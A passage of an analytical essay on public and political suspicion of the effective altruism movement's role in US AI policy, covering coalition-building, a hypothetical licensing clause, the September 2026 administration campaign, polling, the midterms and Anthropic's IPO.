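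Humility also affects how people write policy. Ngo developed this point in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). He said that a start-up that fails mostly hurts its backers, but a movement large enough to shape regulation can do enormous harm. He gave the example of environmentalism, which he said had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, a claim he called somewhat controversial. On AI, he said that people who fear misuse by terrorists or reckless companies want central control, while people who fear that a few officials or executives will monopolise it want power spread out. A rule that both groups could trust would need strong checks and balances, like those in a constitution, rather than just an agency with a veto over AI releases.

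He also urged the movement to cultivate virtue, because politics has few clear rules that show people when they are going wrong. A commenter on the talk objected that "be virtuous" doesn't tell anyone what to do. Other readers doubted that restraint was the right lesson. One commenter on the 2024 post suggested getting better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to another of Ngo's posts, recommends working with money and power instead of trying to reform the community's norms. That might produce more legislation, but it would also mean more of the behavior that outsiders already distrust.

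### Coalition-building

Eight of the 17 interviewees thought the AI safety community was too insular. Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that it should work with AI ethicists, the researchers concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Both groups want more testing, independent audits and a ban on releasing systems that fail safety criteria. The summary of the interviews suggests that AI's critics could cooperate without agreeing on priorities, as environmentalists do when some care most about birds and others about rising seas.

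This self-criticism comes from a narrow circle. FAR.AI's page on the interviews, *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports no consensus about the movement's mistakes, and a commenter on a companion post, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, thought the interviewees were culturally close to Open Philanthropy. Another reader had heard that ethicists rebuffed such approaches. Raji and Venkatasubramanian complained to POLITICO about where Congress's attention went, and agreement about audits would not settle that complaint. To satisfy them, a partner would have to spend time and money on biased hiring software.

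The public is another possible ally. Ngo thought that informing people was much less likely to look like a power grab than influencing officials directly. One reader of the interviews advised starting with what people already fear, such as losing their jobs or living under a tyrant equipped with AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the more self-interested argument that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

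Donors affect how broad a coalition looks. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, warned in *The Flood* that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" galvanises opponents and raises suspicion. He wrote that Washington's AI safety groups amounted to a handful of organisations with similar tactics, and he wanted donors to fund a wider range of groups and reach candidates across the political spectrum. Some members of Congress were already working across party lines. In September 2026 a group of them asked House leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

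But funding a coalition can make it look fake. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile critic called a self-described "nonpartisan social movement" on AI a front built to infiltrate the right, and tied it to Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner ran a story on the "odd origins" of Humans First, an AI campaign it traced from effective altruists to Trump's supporters. People who join such a campaign may be sincere about AI, but if they learn late who paid for it, they have reason to feel used. Outreach to conservatives therefore depends on early disclosure more than most work does.

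Broad alliances can also change the people who build them. Some effective altruists fear that organisations that hire people for their connections and take up whatever subject is popular will gradually lose interest in the catastrophes they set out to prevent. An outsider may see the same change as democratic, because the newcomers have gained a say in what the group does.

### An invented example: drafting a licensing clause

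Suppose a senator asks a fellow to help draft a clause requiring companies to get a federal licence before they train any AI model using more than a certain amount of computing power. A nonprofit pays the fellow's salary, and its largest donor is a foundation that owns shares in an AI company and has funded think tanks that favour licensing.

If she follows the advice on transparency, she first gives the chief of staff a one-page note disclosing the nonprofit, the foundation, the shares, the grants and her personal support for licensing. The office shows the note to everyone it consults about the clause. Nobody can then fairly accuse her of hiding anything, but Stretton's objection stands, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. To remove it, she would have to pass the work to a colleague, and the office would lose the only person who understands what the computing threshold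 means.

With more humility, she would revise the draft to offer the senator a reporting rule and a liability rule as alternatives to the licence, with the best case against each. Under the licensing option, an agency would set the threshold after public comment, companies could appeal a refusal in court, and the requirement would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it. Critics would find it hard to describe that as one movement's master plan. But if she is right about the danger, the law might lapse just when the country needed it. Critics could still say that licences favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, including the one whose shares the foundation owns.

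To build a coalition, the senator would look for a co-sponsor from the other party, and the staff would consult start-ups, open-source developers and civil rights groups. They might add a requirement to test models for discrimination in hiring and lending. This would partly answer the charge that attention to distant catastrophes crowds out attention to present harms, but it might lose the vote of someone like Ted Cruz, who dismisses concerns about such discrimination. If the foundation turned out to fund several of the groups consulted, critics would call their support manufactured.

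Even if she did all of this, a private donor would still be paying for work that Congress needs, and only Congress can change that. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution by themselves and that government needed the expertise "in-house, permanently". *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Max Moran, 2026) called for rebuilding the in-house technology office that Congress lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. A smaller change was under way by October. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the Texas Republican was recruiting an AI fellow directly for his own staff, apparently the first House member to recruit someone to work only on AI.

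## How much weight the perceptions deserve

Disclosing one's funders unasked, or giving a senator the arguments against one's own proposal, takes time and can reduce one's influence. How much of this is worth doing depends partly on how much harm suspicion does, and people in the field disagree about that. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo wrote that damage to reputation builds up over time and feeds an "us vs them" mentality, most visibly in the quarrel over open-source AI. This mentality makes it harder to find out what is true. But he also warned that people easily overestimate how much bad publicity matters, and that their efforts to avoid it often do more harm than the publicity itself.

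### How suspicion builds up

On 9 September 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged, then rose further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

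Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, at first took Coxon's story more or less at face value but changed his mind within a week. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called the resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by an ideological group that Coxon had belonged to before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

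Coxon left two months before his equity vested, a sacrifice that ought to reassure a suspicious observer. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt but discounted the warning because of his associates. Once people have a theory of how a network operates, they fit new events into it, and even a sacrifice can look like a tactic. Goertzel's response illustrates Ngo's point about accumulation well, though it is only one writer's reaction. Suspicion also did not stop the warning from being heard, since by Goertzel's account more than a hundred million people read Coxon's post within a day.

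Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends in the movement's intellectual circle for nearly twenty years, used to consider the movement harmless and easy to ignore. In *EA Safety* (2026), he wrote that it had become "too big and consequential to safely ignore". He was reacting to the movement's size, which better public relations would not change.

### The price of avoiding bad publicity

Ngo gave no examples of cases where avoiding publicity did more harm than the publicity would have, but they are easy to imagine. A policy group might drop a sound proposal before anyone has opposed it, for fear that a reporter would call it an EA plot.

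Abandoning the label has drawbacks too. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves simply people working on AI safety. They want to build organisations and political alliances too large for a niche ideology, so the post isn't evidence that bad publicity drove them away. The movement still loses people who could have defended it, and hostile readers can treat the new name as a disguise.

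Attention can also be useful. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. He told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). He said the movement was "on an up" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. But Robinson's job is to be encouraging, and a well-attended conference mostly shows that sympathisers are still enthusiastic, which is very weak evidence of whether a chief of staff would take a fellow.

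### Would the parties have divided anyway?

A later reviewer of Ngo's post gave it a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its facts but thought that Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of party politics once voters cared about it. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially into two camps, and that any prominent issue will divide them without something like proportional or score voting. People who work on AI safety can't reform the electoral system, so they face a trade-off, because a law needs public attention to pass and that attention makes the subject partisan.

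If this is right, courtesy will do little to prevent a party split. The polling is consistent with this view. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey taken from 18 to 21 September 2026. But the White House had begun attacking AI "doomers" a few days earlier, and it is impossible to tell from a single poll whether the division was bound to come or the president had just encouraged it.

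The split was also far from complete, as the bipartisan appeal to House leaders that same month showed. Much of the suspicion has nothing to do with party. The ethics watchdogs who complained in 2023 about who was paying congressional staff would have done so under any electoral system.

### The campaign of September 2026

The hardest test of these arguments so far began on 14 September, five days after Coxon's resignation. An X account belonging to the Department of War's research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian", and President Trump told Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole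 thing is a hoax."

By 15 September, Scribner was reporting that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was formerly the White House's "AI czar", had said EA-linked organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could make America less competitive. A White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at its interest in animal welfare. On 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

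Forlini quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" was a means to "strong arm the United States military into submission", but gave no date. Hegseth was complaining about pressure on the armed forces, while the other officials were mostly attacking regulation, so his remark may come from an earlier dispute.

In 2023, critics mainly feared that effective altruists were serving AI companies. The administration later accused them of obstructing the industry and helping China catch up. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, made this newer charge most fully. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), he wrote that the movement wanted to restrict Americans' access to AI, and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard, a small group convinced that it alone understood the future.

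Critics kept making the older charge. Crozier (2026) linked the warnings about AI to Anthropic's allies in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation published on 17 September. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in October, that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

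The accusations contradict each other but do not cancel out, because critics on both sides object to a small, rich network having so much say over AI, however it uses that say. Sankar wrote that the movement's institutions agreed on only one thing about the future, "that you should not be in control of it." A socialist could make the same complaint about the same donors. Moving closer to the industry or further from it would satisfy one set of critics and aggravate the other. Limits on what any donor or official can decide alone would partly satisfy both.

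### Fight back or keep quiet

The campaign caused an argument on the effective altruism movement's forum. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who is an effective altruist and a conservative, called it the most serious public relations crisis in the movement's history, worse than FTX. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, Miller (2026) was already angry with Sacks for dismissing Humans First, an AI safety campaign Miller belongs to, as a "censorship power play". He wanted effective altruists to correct the slanders on social media, and complained that the movement's large organisations seemed to be asleep.

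Some readers preferred not to respond. They expected the president to lose interest, and thought that replies would prolong the story and make it seem more serious than it was. One pointed out that the slogan came from a departmental account, not from Hegseth. Another said that nothing that had happened deserved to be called a scandal, whereas FTX plainly was one. Miller replied that the public decides what counts as a scandal. He was right about how reputations work, but the difference between a real scandal and a perceived one still matters when choosing a response. FTX gave people a real reason to distrust the movement's judgment. Much of the September campaign was name-calling, which the movement could answer without changing its conduct.

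People on the forum also disagreed about whether conservatives were worth approaching. One commenter called Trump's movement the antithesis of everything effective altruism stands for. Miller found this patronising and said such talk was exactly why the movement had alienated conservatives. He did not expect to persuade Trump or Sacks, but thought that commentators who knew little about effective altruism, such as Ben Shapiro, might reconsider. Another commenter suspected that some of the movement's leaders secretly welcomed the attacks because being Trump's enemy would appeal to young left-wing recruits. Miller thought that would be a very bad strategy. Accepting the role of Trump's enemy would make life harder for every fellow in a Republican office.

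A more practical proposal was to spend more on communications. One commenter estimated from public figures that the Centre for Effective Altruism spent $0.8 million to $0.9 million on marketing and communications in 2025, about 4% of its total spending. The commenter wanted to raise this to 10% or even 15%, with most of the increase taken from the budget for events, which mainly serve people already in the movement. The commenter also reported that the Centre says its difficulty is hiring, not money. Miller suspected that organisations were too fussy about candidates' knowledge of effective altruism and should hire experienced communicators from outside the movement. The Centre's media relations manager replied that the team was taking the situation seriously.

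Most of these people were arguing about the general public's perceptions. Someone seeking a policy job has an audience of a few hundred officials and congressional staff, many of whom have worked with a Horizon fellow and can judge from experience. A rebuttal on X will seldom affect them much, although their employers may well worry about what voters have read there.

### What the numbers can show

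The first evidence against Miller's claim of a "most serious crisis" was traffic to Wikipedia's article on effective altruism. A reader reported that the September surge in views looked smaller than the one in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to the movement, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. It was much smaller than the one after FTX collapsed. Views had also fallen a good deal over the previous thirty days, although the longer trend seemed to be upward.

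Page views only reflect people who look something up. Miller doubted that the influencers repeating the president's message were reading an encyclopaedia, and another commenter made a similar point about X, where few people click on links. The comparison is decent evidence that fewer people were looking into effective altruism than in 2022, but it doesn't show how many had picked up the idea that the movement was un-American, or whether any of them worked in Congress.

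Forlini cited a POLITICO poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and observed that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks. The campaign clearly had not talked most of the public out of its fears, but the poll doesn't show that it backfired. Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown came just before the poll, and either could have raised the number. Concern might have been even higher if the president had kept quiet. The question also didn't measure trust in effective altruists, since someone can fear AI and still resent the people who have been warning about it.

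Among polls, one by The Economist seems to bear most directly on the movement's standing. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine and charity helped to inspire effective altruism, cited it in the movement's defence in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He said that most people familiar with effective altruism's tenets supported the movement, but gave no figures.

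Much depends on who counts as familiar with effective altruism. After FTX collapsed, YouGov found that 22% of Americans said they knew of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a forum post by researchers who had run their own survey, judged it exceptionally unlikely that so many did. Of the 6,130 people they surveyed, 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks on whether they really had. At that rate, a poll of 1,000 people would include about 26 who knew what they were being asked about. The share has presumably risen since, but people who know the movement's tenets still probably include many who looked into it because they found it appealing.

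An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that most Americans who were aware of effective altruism viewed it positively, although some associated it with scandals such as FTX. Those who had never heard of it were nearly all positive or neutral about its core ideas. These findings offer limited comfort to people in AI policy, because a voter can admire the malaria nets and saved lives that Singer emphasises in his defence and still object to a donor paying for a senator's AI adviser.

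### Jobs, elections and laws

Washington has kept hiring people from the network, which suggests that the suspicion has not been very damaging. Horizon kept placing fellows with both parties after the 2023 articles, and some of its alumni have gone on to jobs at the Department of War, whose account posted the slogan.

These cases show that people with EA ties could still gain access, but not how many were turned away. A hiring manager who passes over an applicant because of a former employer has no reason to say so, and nobody keeps a list of fellowships that offices quietly declined. One forum commenter called the EA label a personal liability, but that describes how it feels to carry the label and doesn't establish whether anyone has missed out on a job because of it. Claims about damage to careers will rest on anecdotes until someone compares how similar applicants fare with and without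 EA-linked employers on their CVs.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test, but equally hard to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, the industry's did poorly, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. These results are hard to reconcile with Miller's fear that the attacks would cripple the cause. But voters had many other reasons to punish Republicans, and a candidate backed by a safety group could win without anyone considering the views of effective altruists.

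The result also changes whose suspicion matters. From January, Democrats will run the committees that write AI bills, so criticism from the left may count for more than it did in September. Any bill will still need Trump's signature, which makes it risky to dismiss Republicans.

### Closeness to the companies

Some critics on the left would say that this attention to image is misplaced. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. On this view, the public has noticed a real defect, and spending more on communications would only help to hide it.

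Williams published on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. The share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale had created a crop of billionaires and multimillionaires who were effective altruists, or "EA-curious", or "hiding in plain sight". That last category is unfair, since nobody could prove they didn't belong to it. But people do move between the funder Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith made the same move in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude, and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

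Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) made a related charge, that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It noted that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. This was Manifund's own choice, and even someone who believes in second chances can see why an outsider would take it as a sign of a closed circle.

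Some people in the field are critical of Anthropic, however. The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a public statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed it, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who write the center's newsletter. The statement weakens any claim that everyone who warns about AI is working for the company, but it does much less to answer Williams's narrower point about money and jobs. A Senate office that shares that worry can ask whether a fellow's sponsor owns shares in an AI company and whether the fellow hopes to work for one.
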